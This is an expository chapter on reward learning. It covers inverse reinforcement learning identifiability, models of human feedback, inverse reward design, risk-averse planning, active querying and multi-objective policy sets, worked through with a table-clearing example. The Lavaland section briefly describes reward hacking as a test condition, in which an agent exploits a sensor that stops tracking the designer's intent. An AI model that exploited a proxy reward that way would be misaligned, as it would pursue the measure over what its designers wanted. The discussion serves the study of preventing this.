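These experiments show that QVIRL can approximate the posterior well when the model of the person is correct. The demonstrators were programs that followed the noisy-choice formula, and the researchers gave QVIRL the correct β. With real people, the intervals could be much less reliable.

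### What more data cannot settle

Some uncertainty remains however much of the person's behaviour the robot observes, even if the features include everything the person cares about. For example, the robot can't learn the weight of a feature that is the same for every option. If the designer adds noise as a third feature and all four ways of clearing the table are equally noisy, noise adds the same amount to the value of each option and cancels out of every comparison. If every fast option is also loud, the robot can learn only about the combined effect of speed and noise. The robot also can't determine the overall scale of the weights unless the designer knows β.

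Demonstrations leave further gaps in what we can infer about a reward function. Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, for a person who follows the noisy-choice formula with a known β, two reward functions produce the same behaviour if and only if they differ by some combination of two changes.

Potential shaping is the freedom that Cao and colleagues described with their function v. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ can be any function of the state. Over a run, the added terms cancel, except for one that depends on the starting state, which no action can affect.

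The other change moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. If carrying a glass breaks it 10% of the time, a penalty of 10 for each breakage has the same effect on behaviour as a penalty of 1 for each carry.

As long as the environment stays the same, the learned reward ranks every policy in the same order as the true reward. But if sturdier glasses reduce breakages to 1%, the penalty for breakages averages 0.1 per carry, while the penalty for carrying is still 1.

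Even a tiny change in the environment can matter if the rewards are extreme. For example, a reward function might add 1,000 when the glass breaks and subtract about 111 when it does not. At a breakage rate of 10%, these additions average zero, so they cannot be inferred from behaviour. At 11%, they average about 11 per carry, which could lead a robot to carry glasses just to break them.

Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this result. They measure the distance between reward functions on a scale where 0 means two functions rank all policies the same way and 1 is the distance between a function and its opposite. If the transition probabilities change at all, the functions that explained the original behaviour equally well include two that are a distance of 1 apart. The same is true if the discount factor changes, except in environments where actions have no effect.

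These results cover all possible reward functions. A linear family with a few features and limited weights excludes most of the problematic ones, but some can remain. For example, a designer might reward progress towards the sink with a feature equal to γ times the closeness after each step, minus the closeness before it. This is potential shaping, so no number of demonstrations in that environment can reveal the feature's weight.

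### Errors in the model of the person

The robot also needs to know how the person's choices depend on their reward function. Skalse and Abate show which mistakes about this dependence are harmless with unlimited data. If only β is wrong, the robot learns the true reward multiplied by a positive number, so it still ranks all policies correctly. For the noisy-choice model, no other kind of error always preserves the full ranking.

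Preserving only the optimal policies is easier. The noisy-choice model still identifies them if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often, whatever the exact probabilities. A model that assumes perfect choices has no such tolerance for error.

A designer who fixes the scale of the weights as well as β can lose the protection against a wrong β. Suppose the person's true λ is 0.1 and their true β is 0.2, but the robot assumes β = 1 and keeps the weights summing to one. If it asks the person to choose between A and B many times, they choose B about 73% of the time. With β = 1, that rate corresponds to λ = 0.55, so the robot infers this value and clears the table by method B. Method B is worth 6.1 to the person, while C would have been worth 9. If the weights could have any positive scale, the robot would, after enough varied comparisons, infer weights one-fifth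 as large as the true ones but in the correct ratio.

Bajgar and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong β on QVIRL. With few demonstrations, QVIRL did best with a β that understated the expert's reliability. In general, slightly underestimating β was safer than overestimating it.

Errors about the discount factor or the transition probabilities can be much more damaging. Skalse and Abate prove that even an arbitrarily small error in either one rules out any guarantee that the learned reward will be within 0.5 of the true reward on their scale, a distance at which two reward functions are almost unrelated. For example, if the model uses γ₁ and the true discount factor is γ₂, potential shaping terms no longer cancel, and each step leaves an extra (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′), which can be large if Φ is large. The usual models also assume that people discount by a constant factor, whereas behavioural research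 suggests that discounting is closer to hyperbolic, with a rate that falls for longer delays.

These worst cases do not show that a typical small error ruins the inference. Skalse and Abate also prove that small errors in the observed policy can lead to large errors in the reward, but they note that the proof relies on rewards very close to zero. A person with such a reward is nearly indifferent, so a slight change in their behaviour could suggest the opposite preference. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments in which inaccurate models of people led to large errors in the inferred reward, but better models reduced those errors.

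Learning the model of the person from the same behaviour does not by itself solve the problem. Someone who always takes the best action for one reward behaves exactly like someone who always takes the worst action for the opposite reward. As Skalse and Abate recount, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that preferring simple explanations is not enough to rule out degenerate ones like this.

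*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers a person who is still learning and whose average shortfall from optimal behaviour shrinks to zero. A robot can do almost as well as this person by copying their most recent action in each state, but no method is guaranteed to recover the size of the rewards. For example, someone who has discovered their favourite kind of film may never watch another kind again, so their choices don't show how much worse the others are. If the person instead keeps making noisy choices while their estimates approach the true rewards, the robot can recover the rewards from how often they choose each option, as long as the designer fixes the rewards' total and knows β.

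### Summed reward or regret

People often compare short clips of behaviour instead of complete runs, and researchers disagree about how to model these comparisons. The usual model assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher summed reward. Knox and colleagues propose that people prefer the clip with less regret, meaning that its actions fall less far short of optimal behaviour. Regret is the sum over the clip of

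V(s) − Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the highest action value available in state s. If chance plays no part and there is no discounting, the regret of a clip equals the value of its first state, minus the summed reward, minus the value of its last state. Where the clip starts and ends therefore matters as well as what happens in between. Both models put their measure into the logistic formula.

Knox and colleagues compare two clips of a car. In one, the car speeds towards a wall but has not hit it yet. In the other, it escapes an imminent crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher summed reward because the scrape carries a penalty, but the second has less regret.

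Unlimited comparisons based on regret provably always identify the optimal policies, even if the person never makes mistakes, but comparisons based on summed reward may not. Suppose a safe action earns 0 and a gamble has an even chance of losing 10 or winning a positive amount. If the win is worth 9, the safe action is better, and if it is worth 11, the gamble is better. But a person who compares the outcomes without error will rank the win first and the loss last in either case.

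In principle, the robot could get the missing information from the person's mistakes. With β = 1, the person would mistakenly choose the safe outcome over the win about once in 8,100 comparisons if the win were worth 9, and about once in 60,000 if it were worth 11. In practice, the robot would need a huge number of answers and an extremely accurate model of the person's mistakes to tell these cases apart.

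Summed reward causes another problem when clips are the same length but complete runs are not. The number of steps is then a feature that never varies between the clips, so adding a constant to the reward for every step changes both totals equally and leaves the comparisons the same. But the constant can reverse which behaviour is best over a complete run. With a reward of −1 per step, the robot should reach its goal quickly, whereas with +1 it should avoid the goal for as long as possible.

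To see which model fits people better, Knox and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and taught them a game in which a delivery van moved around a ten-by-ten grid. The reward was +50 for reaching the destination, −50 for hitting a sheep, and −1 or −2 per step, depending on the road surface. Each worker then judged 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After excluding people who seemed to have misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

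Each model's score is its average log loss, which is lower when the model gives higher probabilities to the answers people gave. The regret model scored 0.57 and the summed-reward model 0.62, compared with 0.69 for giving each option a 50% chance. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the observed answers, so the regret model fitted better, but neither model predicted people very accurately.

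The choice of model mattered most when data were scarce. Knox and colleagues divided the preferences into groups and learned a reward from each. With about 180 or more preferences, the regret and summed-reward models both always led to near-optimal policies. With between about 18 and 90, the regret model did so more often. The summed-reward model produced policies worse than random without the preferences that the researchers had collected specifically to help it.

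This is good evidence for regret in one game whose rewards the participants had been taught. It's less clear that people would judge by regret in an unfamiliar task, where they may not know what optimal behaviour looks like. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the quality of decisions or the desirability of outcomes, and that training or how a question is presented can influence which they judge.

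Using regret also makes comparisons less convenient, because the robot has to find or approximate the optimal values for every candidate reward, as it does with demonstrations, and the log-probability of an answer may no longer be concave in the weights. In deterministic tasks without discounting, a designer can avoid choosing between the two models by showing people complete runs that start in the same state. Both models then give the same probabilities, though people have to watch longer clips.

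## Acting and asking while the weights are uncertain

A robot with a posterior over the weights still needs a rule for choosing what to do. The most common rule is to pick the policy with the highest expected reward, averaged over the posterior. In a linear family, this rule uses only the posterior mean.

### Planning with the mean weights

A policy's feature expectations µ(π) don't depend on the weights, so averaging over the posterior affects only the weights:

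E[V(π)] = E[w · µ(π)] = E[w] · µ(π).

The right-hand side is the policy's value to a person whose weights equal the posterior mean. A robot that maximises expected reward therefore acts as if it were certain that the person's weights equal that mean, however wide the posterior is.

In the table-clearing example, after the person says they prefer B to A, the posterior probabilities of λ = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 are 0.518, 0.426 and 0.057. The posterior mean of λ is 0.316.

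| Way of clearing | Value at λ = 0.1 | Value at λ = 0.5 | Value at λ = 0.9 | Average over the posterior | Worst of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 9 | 3.16 | 1 |
| B | 6.1 | 6.5 | 6.9 | 6.32 | 6.1 |
| C | 9 | 5 | 1 | 6.84 | 1 |
| D | 7.05 | 5.25 | 3.45 | 6.08 | 3.45 |

C has the highest average value, so the robot chooses C, as it would if it knew that λ was 0.316. But there is about a 6% chance that λ is 0.9, in which case C is worth only 1. A robot that judged each option by its worst value would choose B, which is worth at least 6.1.

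Uncertainty also matters for a robot that isn't cautious if it can learn something before it acts. Suppose it can first ask the person to compare B with C. The person has a 43% chance of preferring B, which would raise the mean of λ to 0.527 and make B the best choice, with an average value of 6.53. If the person prefers C, the mean falls to 0.155 and C has an average value of 8.45. Asking first therefore gives an average of 7.62, which is 0.78 more than acting at once, so the question is worth asking if the burden on the person is less than 0.78. Learning λ exactly would add 1.09.

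### A written reward as evidence

Caution helps only if the posterior is wide where the robot's information is poor. If a robot takes a hand-written reward function literally, it has no uncertainty about the reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead treats the written function as evidence about the true one.

In their example, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She has maps of grass and dirt in mind and doesn't think of lava. Her reward function produces good behaviour on those maps, but so would many others, including one with a heavy penalty for lava. The robot should therefore consider all of them plausible, whatever weight Alice's function gives to lava.

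The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward function if it leads to behaviour that is good, by the true reward, in the training environment. Let w̃ be the written weights and w a candidate for the true ones. Let µ(w̃) be the feature expectations of a robot that approximately optimises w̃ in the training environment. Then

P(w̃ | w) = exp(β w · µ(w̃)) / Z(w), with Z(w) = ∫ exp(β w · µ(v)) dv,

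where the integral runs over every weight vector v that the designer could have written. Here β measures how good the designer is at writing reward functions.

This formula explains why the robot stays unsure about lava. The training map has no lava, so the lava entry of µ is zero for every reward function Alice could have written. The lava weight is multiplied by zero in the numerator and in Z(w), so the likelihood is the same whether that weight is −100 or +100. If the prior treats the lava weight as independent of the others, the posterior for the lava weight is the same as its prior.

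However, the posterior alone does not keep the robot out of lava. If the prior on the lava weight is symmetric around zero, the weight's mean is zero, and a robot that plans with the mean weights crosses lava as if it were neutral ground. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine their inference with cautious planning.

The normaliser Z(w) is the hard part of the calculation. It depends on w, so it does not cancel when the robot compares candidates, and the robot must solve a planning problem for each v in the integral. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One replaces the integral with a sum over a finite sample of weight vectors, plus the candidate w itself. The other integrates over trajectories instead of written reward functions, which is equivalent to assuming that the designer gave β demonstrations with average features µ(w̃) and then running a standard method,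 maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The value of β is larger when the robot trusts the designer more.

### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on a grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map was 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell.

In the two easier tests, the robot had features that identified the terrain. One test introduced lava, which the robot could detect with a feature that never varied in training. The other used two sensors that agreed on the training map, but on the test map one registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. This imitates reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a measure that no longer tracks what the designer wanted. In both tests, a robot that used inverse reward design and planned cautiously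 made fewer of these mistakes than one that took the written reward literally.

The harder tests replaced the terrain features with 50-dimensional observations whose distribution depended on the terrain, none labelled as lava. The intended rewards were +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one version, the researchers fitted a linear reward to 1,000 sampled observations of these three terrains. The cautious robot still avoided lava, because reward functions that penalised lava-like observations fitted the training behaviour equally well.

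In the other version, a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target. Every method did worse, because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as a target. The classifier also discarded much of the information that would have shown the lava to be unfamiliar.

These results show that the method can work when a designer forgets a type of terrain. No human designers took part, so the tests can't show whether real people make the kind of errors the formula assumes.

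### The zero point

To plan cautiously, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sampled weight vectors from the posterior and chose the trajectory with the best worst-case reward. They could pick the worst vector once for the whole trajectory or separately at each step. Picking it at each step was much more robust, probably because the sample then needs to contain, for each terrain, a vector that assigns that terrain a low reward, rather than a single vector that assigns all of them low rewards.

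Worst-case planning also depends on which outcome scores zero, and that choice is usually arbitrary. Suppose the designer measures speed and care in the table example relative to C, by subtracting C's features from every option's. C is now worth 0 at every λ. The worst values of A, B and D become −8, −2.9 and −1.95, so the rule that chose B now chooses C. If the designer measures relative to A, the rule chooses A. In general, the rule picks whichever option is set to zero unless another option is better under every weight vector in the sample. The mean-weights rule avoids this problem because moving the zero point changes every option's average by the same amount.

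The designer therefore has to choose a meaningful reference point. One option is the robot's initial state, which encourages the robot to stay put when it is very unsure. Another is the average behaviour on the training map, which worked best in Lavaland. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this result to the similarity between their training and test maps, and expect the right choice to vary from case to case.

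Caution can also make a robot miss good things, because these can be unfamiliar too. A robot that avoids lava because it doesn't know lava's weight in the reward function will avoid a giant pot of gold for the same reason. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that it will be better to use the posterior to ask the designer about anything unfamiliar.

### Between the average and the worst case

A single improbable weight vector can determine the worst case. Conditional value at risk is less extreme because it averages the value over the worst 1 − α share of the posterior. With α = 0.9, the worst tenth for C consists of the 5.7% chance that C is worth 1 and part of the chance that it is worth 5, so its conditional value at risk is about 2.7, compared with 6.1 for B.

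Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, choose the policy that maximises

θ E[V(π)] + (1 − θ) CVaR(π),

where CVaR is the conditional value at risk and θ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the average counts. At θ = 1 this is planning with the mean weights. A robot that had to commit itself to one of the four ways would choose B until θ passed about 0.86, and C after that.

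Their method, BROIL, also allows a policy to randomise, which can make it less sensitive to the weights. If the robot uses C one time in eleven and B otherwise, its average speed and average care are both 6.36, so the average value is 6.36 whatever λ is. This is more than the 6.1 that B guarantees. The protection applies only on average, because on any one evening the person gets either B or C.

A policy's value is linear in how often it takes each action in each state, so the optimisation is a linear programme, which computers can solve efficiently. Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the objective to continuous states and unknown dynamics.

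One of their tests concerned factory machines. Replacing parts is expensive, while doing nothing usually costs little but occasionally costs a great deal, especially for older machines. When the robot planned with the mean, it never replaced anything. The most cautious policy always replaced parts in the oldest of the four age groups and sometimes in the middle two. Intermediate policies gave up a little average reward for a large improvement in the worst cases.

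The zero point also mattered in a second test, in which a demonstrator crossed only white cells and the robot had to decide whether to take a shortcut through red ones. When BROIL measured value relative to the demonstrator's, its most cautious policy avoided red entirely. When it measured absolute value, its most cautious policy crossed one red cell, because white cells might also carry a penalty and the long way round crossed more of them. Brown and colleagues warn that the method does not guarantee safety and may not match people's intuitions about what is safe.

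### Matching what the person achieves

A robot can avoid choosing a prior or β by trying to match the person's feature expectations. Abbeel and Ng showed that a robot that comes within ε of them does at most ε worse than the person for any weights of length at most 1.

Their algorithm builds a collection of policies. In each round, it finds the weights for which the person outperforms every policy in the collection by the widest margin, then adds the best policy for those weights. When this margin falls below ε, some random mixture of the collected policies comes within ε of the person's feature expectations.

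However, a robot that matches a person's features also matches their shortcomings. Suppose the person clears the table using D, with speed 3 and care 7.5. Choosing between B and C by a fair coin toss gives an average speed of 3.5 and an average care of 8, which is worth 0.5 more than D for every λ. A robot designed to treat more speed and more care as better can find this improvement without being given λ, but one that only matches features will not search for it.

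The guarantee also assumes that the robot knows the person's feature expectations, but it has to estimate them from a limited number of demonstrations. Brown, Cui and Niekum say in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that the resulting bounds are too loose to use in practice. In the test with red and white cells, two earlier methods that tried to match the demonstrator's features produced highly random policies, one of which sometimes moved away from the exit.

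### Choosing a question

Because asking a question can be more useful than acting cautiously, the robot needs a way to choose its questions. Planning a whole sequence of them is intractable in general, so most methods choose one at a time.

An early criterion, which Sadigh and colleagues used, is the volume that the answer is expected to remove from the posterior before rescaling. If P(q) is the predicted probability of answer q, this volume is

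1 − Σ P(q)².

The volume removal objective for choosing questions is largest when the robot considers all the answers equally likely. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback*, prove that even a question whose options are identical therefore achieves the maximum. The robot can't predict the answer to such a question, but only because the person has nothing to choose between.

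Information gain avoids this by subtracting the person's own uncertainty:

H(q) − E[H(q | w)].

H is entropy, which measures how unpredictable the answer is in bits. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer, and the second is how uncertain it would still be, on average, if it knew the weights. The difference is large when the robot can't predict the answer but the person can give it easily. For the posterior in the table example, the two criteria disagree:

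| Question | Volume removed | Information gained |
|---|---|---|
| B or C? | 0.491 | 0.54 bits |
| B or an exact copy of B? | 0.500 | 0 bits |

In simulations of four tasks, with 100 repetitions each, Bıyık and colleagues found that the robot learned the weights faster when it chose questions by information gain. They also compared the criteria with people, 15 in two simulated tasks and 12 with a physical robot arm. Each participant answered 15 questions chosen by each criterion, in random order. Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from their answers to those questions.

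Bıyık and colleagues add a stopping rule. Each question has a penalty, such as the time it takes to answer, and the robot stops asking when no question's information gain exceeds its penalty. The designer then has to decide how many seconds of a person's time one bit is worth. Comparing the penalty with the improvement in behaviour, such as the 0.78 the robot gained by asking about B and C, would be more natural, but it takes more planning.

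### Close weights and bad behaviour

The measure of success in the simulations was alignment, the cosine of the angle between the learned and true weight vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. However, a robot with nearly correct weights can behave worse than one whose weights are further off. If λ is really 0.30, C is best, with a value of 7. A robot that estimates 0.38 will choose B and lose 0.7, while one that estimates 0.05 will choose C and lose nothing, although its error is about three times as large.

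*Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) shows the same thing with a robot that plans curved paths and trades path length against jerkiness. The true weights are (0.5, 0.5), and the estimates (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4) both have an alignment of 0.98. On one journey the optimal reward is −5.84, and the estimates lead to −5.92 and −6.36. On another, the second estimate does better than the first and matches the optimum to two decimal places.

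They also prove that alignment short of 1, however close, puts no limit on the lost reward. This worst case is less alarming when the features have limits. Let π* be the best policy for the true weights w, and π′ the best policy for the estimate w′. Since π′ is at least as good as π* under w′, the loss satisfies

w · µ(π*) − w · µ(π′) ≤ (w − w′) · (µ(π*) − µ(π′)) ≤ ‖w − w′‖ ‖µ(π*) − µ(π′)‖.

If the weights have length 1, the loss can be unlimited only if the feature expectations can differ without limit. Close weights give some protection, but how much depends on the available policies.

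Alignment was weakly correlated with the reward obtained in ordinary cases too, averaging only 0.41 to 0.45 across 1,000 combinations of simulated users and planning problems in each of three tasks. Reward in the training problem was not a reliable substitute, since its average correlation with reward in related test problems was 0.44 and 0.48 in two tasks and 0.80 in the third. The best test of learned weights is therefore how the robot performs in several new situations.

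### Questions that change behaviour

The same reasoning applies to choosing questions. B is the best way to clear the table for any λ between about 0.36 and 0.67. Once the robot knows that λ lies in that range, it can still learn more about λ by asking further questions, but the answers won't change how it clears this table.

Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer specify what the robot needs to get right. The designer supplies a function f(w, w′) that is high when two weight vectors have similar effects, for example because they rank a set of trajectories in the same way. The robot then asks the question that maximises

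Σ E[ P(q | w) P(q | w′) f(w, w′) ] / P(q),

where the sum runs over the possible answers, and w and w′ are independent draws from the current posterior. Pairs count for more if both would probably lead to the same answer, so the formula gives the similarity that the robot can expect among the weights that remain after the answer. The robot can compute it from one set of samples without updating the posterior for every possible question. Information gain is a special case.

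This approach is especially useful when the robot learns in one setting and acts in another, because the designer can define f using trajectories from the second setting. Ellis and colleagues tried it in three such cases:

- In an artificial problem with 15 features, 10 of the features had a different distribution in the new setting.
- In a feeding task, a robot learned where to hold a spoon with one model of arm and then used another.
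- In a language task, it learned weights for 11 properties of text, such as reading level and sentiment, from a Reddit forum about veterinary questions and applied them to one about philosophy.

Their method outperformed information gain in all three cases, by up to 85%. The answers came from simulated people who chose the better option about 95% of the time, so the experiments do not show whether real people would find the questions easy.

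Brown and colleagues' work on risk-aware questions focuses instead on the robot's current policy. The robot finds the state from which this policy might lose the most compared with the best policy, ignoring the most extreme few per cent of the posterior, and asks for a demonstration there. It stops asking when this loss falls below a threshold in every state. In one grid, the robot doesn't know the weight of a blue feature, but every route from the cells on the right crosses blue. A method that looks for uncertain actions keeps asking about those cells, whereas their method asks about a yellow feature that the robot could avoid.

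A robot can also ask designers about reward functions directly. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah et al., 2018) gives the example of a flight-booking assistant. Alice adjusts its reward function until it picks the right flight from a training list, a nonstop daytime flight for $7. She forgets to penalise overnight flights and never notices. To find out whether she minds them, the assistant offers her two reward functions that both ignore stopovers. One would pick a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. Her choice shows which of these two flights she prefers, though both are worse than the $7 one. Her final reward function could not have shown this preference.

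In simulations, asking as few as five questions built from small, random sets of reward functions led to better results in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design. Mindermann and colleagues plan with the posterior mean, and their method can't learn about a feature absent from the training environment, such as lava. *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) addresses both limitations by asking questions about successive batches of new environments and planning cautiously in the meantime.

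### Features that the teacher neglected

A robot can combine demonstrations with questions. Bıyık and colleagues prove that, under their model, it learns at least as much by collecting the demonstrations first. The proof assumes that the demonstrations follow the noisy-choice formula. In their simulated robot-arm task, where good demonstrations are hard to give, starting with three demonstrations worked less well than starting with one.

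Demonstrations can also mislead because people cannot attend to everything at once. Someone carrying coffee past a laptop and another person may concentrate on the laptop and neglect the distance to the person. The robot could then become confident in the wrong weight for that distance, and would have to use its first questions to correct the error.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from an earlier method that uses statistical patterns in the demonstrations and a language model's judgement of relevance to sort features into those the person attended to, those they neglected, and those that are irrelevant. It then replaces the posterior from the demonstrations with a Gaussian prior that keeps what the robot learned about the attended features, makes the weights of the neglected features completely uncertain, and concentrates the weights of the irrelevant features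 near zero. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about the neglected features, so a robot that chooses questions by information gain automatically asks about them. The robot can also tell the person which features to focus on, and it then assumes that only those features influenced the answer.

In the simulations, a robot arm carried a utensil near a stove or coffee near a laptop. Each scene had four relevant features and four distractors, and the robot began with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of the relevant features. Merker and colleagues measured the true reward of the 20 trajectories that the robot ranked highest under its mean weights. The new prior improved on standard questioning by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, averaged over 20 combinations of scene and neglected features. The largest improvement was 30.8%, after four questions.

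The explanations had mixed effects in the simulations. When the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, performance rose quickly and then declined as the robot asked more questions. Answers only about the distance to the person can't show how to weigh it against the distance to the laptop.

Twelve people then answered questions about the coffee scene. Each tried all four combinations of old or new prior, with or without explanations, and answered ten questions in each of two tasks. The new prior and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and their combined effect was larger than the sum of their separate effects. Explanations made the questions easier to answer, clarified their purpose and reduced the perceived workload. But participants did not feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and their rankings of the four versions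 showed no significant preference. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others.

This is encouraging evidence that a robot should ask people about what they neglected to show it. However, the participants were given the objectives to pursue, and the robot was given the correct grouping of features. In everyday use, the robot would have to work out the grouping itself. In the simulations, when the robot wrongly classified a well-demonstrated feature as neglected, it discarded good information and had to recover it through questions.

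## How one family generates many policies

Each weight vector has at least one best policy, and nearby weight vectors often share one, so the space of weights divides into regions that each have a common best policy. A robot with a best policy for every region can serve anyone whose reward function is in the family as soon as it learns their weights.

### Regions of weight space

In the table-clearing example, the value of each way of clearing the table is a linear function of λ, the share of weight the person puts on speed. The best way at any given λ is the one whose line is highest at that point.

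| λ | Best way | Speed and care | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4/11 | C | 0 and 10 | 10 − 10λ |
| 4/11 to 2/3 | B | 7 and 6 | 6 + λ |
| 2/3 to 1 | A | 10 and 0 | 10λ |

With more features, policy π is best for the weights w that satisfy w · (µ(π) − µ(π′)) ≥ 0 for every other policy π′. These weights form a convex region with flat sides, as do the weights that fit a person's error-free answers.

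The robot's behaviour can change abruptly at a border. At λ = 0.36 the robot should clear the table by C, and at λ = 0.37 by B, which is much faster and much less careful. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) points out that even an infinitesimal change in the weights can cause such a switch. But the person loses little if the robot chooses wrongly near the border. At λ = 0.37, B is worth 6.37 and C is worth 6.30.

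### The policy that no weights select

D, with speed 3 and care 7.5, is missing from the table, although no other way beats it on both features. A and B are less careful, and C is slower. D comes closest to being best at λ = 4/11, where it is worth 5.86 and B and C are each worth 6.36.

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes a similar case. The owner of some mining equipment can send it to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with smaller amounts of both. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it partly satisfies clients with different interests, even if it would not be the most valuable site at any prices for the two minerals.

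Someone who insists on care of at least 7 in every run, and then wants speed, would choose D, because only C and D are careful enough and D is faster. If this person only wanted care to average 7 over many evenings, the robot could be faster by using B on three evenings out of four and C on the fourth. Care would then average 7 and speed 5.25, compared with a speed of 3 for D. But B's care is only 6, so this mix would break the stricter rule on three evenings out of four.

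Since a fair coin toss between B and C beats D on both features on average, D matters only to someone who judges each run separately. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) illustrates the difference with a commuter. If the employer is flexible, early arrivals make up for late ones and only the average matters, but if the employer fines every late arrival, each journey has to be on time. The two ways of judging always agree for a person whose preferences are a weighted sum of the features.

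Judging each run separately also makes planning harder, because the best action can depend on what the robot has already collected. In an example from the 2014 survey, a run's score is the lower of its two feature totals, and the robot must choose between adding (4, 4) and adding (0, 5). It should add (4, 4) if it has collected (3, 3), but (0, 5) if it has collected (5, 0).

A designer can make D selectable by replacing the weighted sum. The Chebyshev rule, for example, selects the option whose largest weighted shortfall from an ideal is smallest. If the ideal is 10 for both features, and the weights are 1/4 on speed and 3/4 on care, the largest weighted shortfall is 1.875 for D, 2.5 for C, 3 for B and 7.5 for A, so D wins. However, this rule lacks the simple arithmetic of the linear family.

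### Coverage sets

A coverage set is a set of policies that contains a best policy for each weight vector in the family. In the table example, A, B and C form a coverage set.

A coverage set can leave out policies that are only ever tied for best. If the robot found a fifth way with speed 3.5 and care 8, it would be best only at λ = 4/11, where it would tie with B and C, so the robot would not need to keep it.

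The set of policies can be finite even though the robot can mix policies in infinitely many ways. Once the weights are fixed, the task is an ordinary Markov decision process, which always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise and depends only on the current state. If there are finitely many states and actions, there are finitely many such policies.

With a coverage set, the robot can plan before it knows what the person wants. When it learns λ, it only has to compare three numbers. The designer can also show people what each policy achieves and let them choose, without asking them for weights. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* recommends preparing such a set when preferences may change, as when a new government has different priorities for military spending.

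It can be hard to tell whether a set is complete. *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (2026) studies which first actions a planner can discard without making anyone in the family worse off. The remaining actions must still lead to every corner of the set of achievable feature expectations. A test that detects every possible omission needs at least as many weight vectors as corners. In the table example, tests at λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.9 would not reveal that B was missing.

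### Combining known policies

The feature expectations µ(π) give a policy's value from the start of a run. Successor features extend this to every state and action:

ψ^π(s, a) = E[ φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + … ],

where φ₀ is the list of features that the robot collects by taking action a in state s, and φ₁, φ₂ and so on are what it collects by following π afterwards. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, built on an idea that Peter Dayan published in 1993. A robot can learn successor features with the same algorithms that learn action values, using features in place of rewards. It can then find the value of each action under any weights with a dot product, w · ψ^π(s, a).

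Generalised policy improvement uses these values to combine several known policies. In each state, the robot takes the action a that maximises

max over known policies π of w · ψ^π(s, a).

For example, suppose a robot clears the glasses first and then the plates, and can do each job quickly or slowly.

| Job | Done quickly | Done slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses | Speed 3, care 0 | Speed 0, care 5 |
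| Plates | Speed 6, care 0 | Speed 0, care 2 |

The robot knows two policies, "always quick" and "always slow". At λ = 0.5 they are worth 4.5 and 3.5. The successor features of "always quick" also give the totals for clearing the glasses slowly and being quick from then on. These are speed 6 and care 5, so that run is worth 5.5. With generalised policy improvement, the robot therefore clears the glasses slowly and the plates quickly, which is better than either known policy and requires no further training.

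Barreto and colleagues proved that the combined policy is at least as good as every policy it draws on, whatever the weights. It may still be worse than the best possible policy, because each comparison assumes that the robot will follow a single known policy from the next step onwards.

### Choosing which weights to solve

The robot still has to decide which policies to learn. In *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer*, Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022) adapted an algorithm called optimistic linear support to make this decision. Their version is called SFOLS.

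1. Find the best policy for each weight vector that puts all the weight on one feature.
2. Find the corner weights, where the best policy found so far changes from one to another.
3. Calculate how much a new policy could improve on the known ones at each corner.
4. Solve the corner with the most room for improvement. If this produces a new policy, add it and update the corners.
5. Stop when every corner has been solved and none has produced an improvement.

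In the table example, SFOLS solves five weight vectors.

| λ | Best known value | Highest possible value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None yet | No limit yet | Finds A |
| 0 | None yet | No limit yet | Finds C |
| 1/2 | 5 | 10 | Finds B |
| 4/11 | 6.36 | 7.45 | No improvement |
| 2/3 | 6.67 | 7.67 | No improvement |

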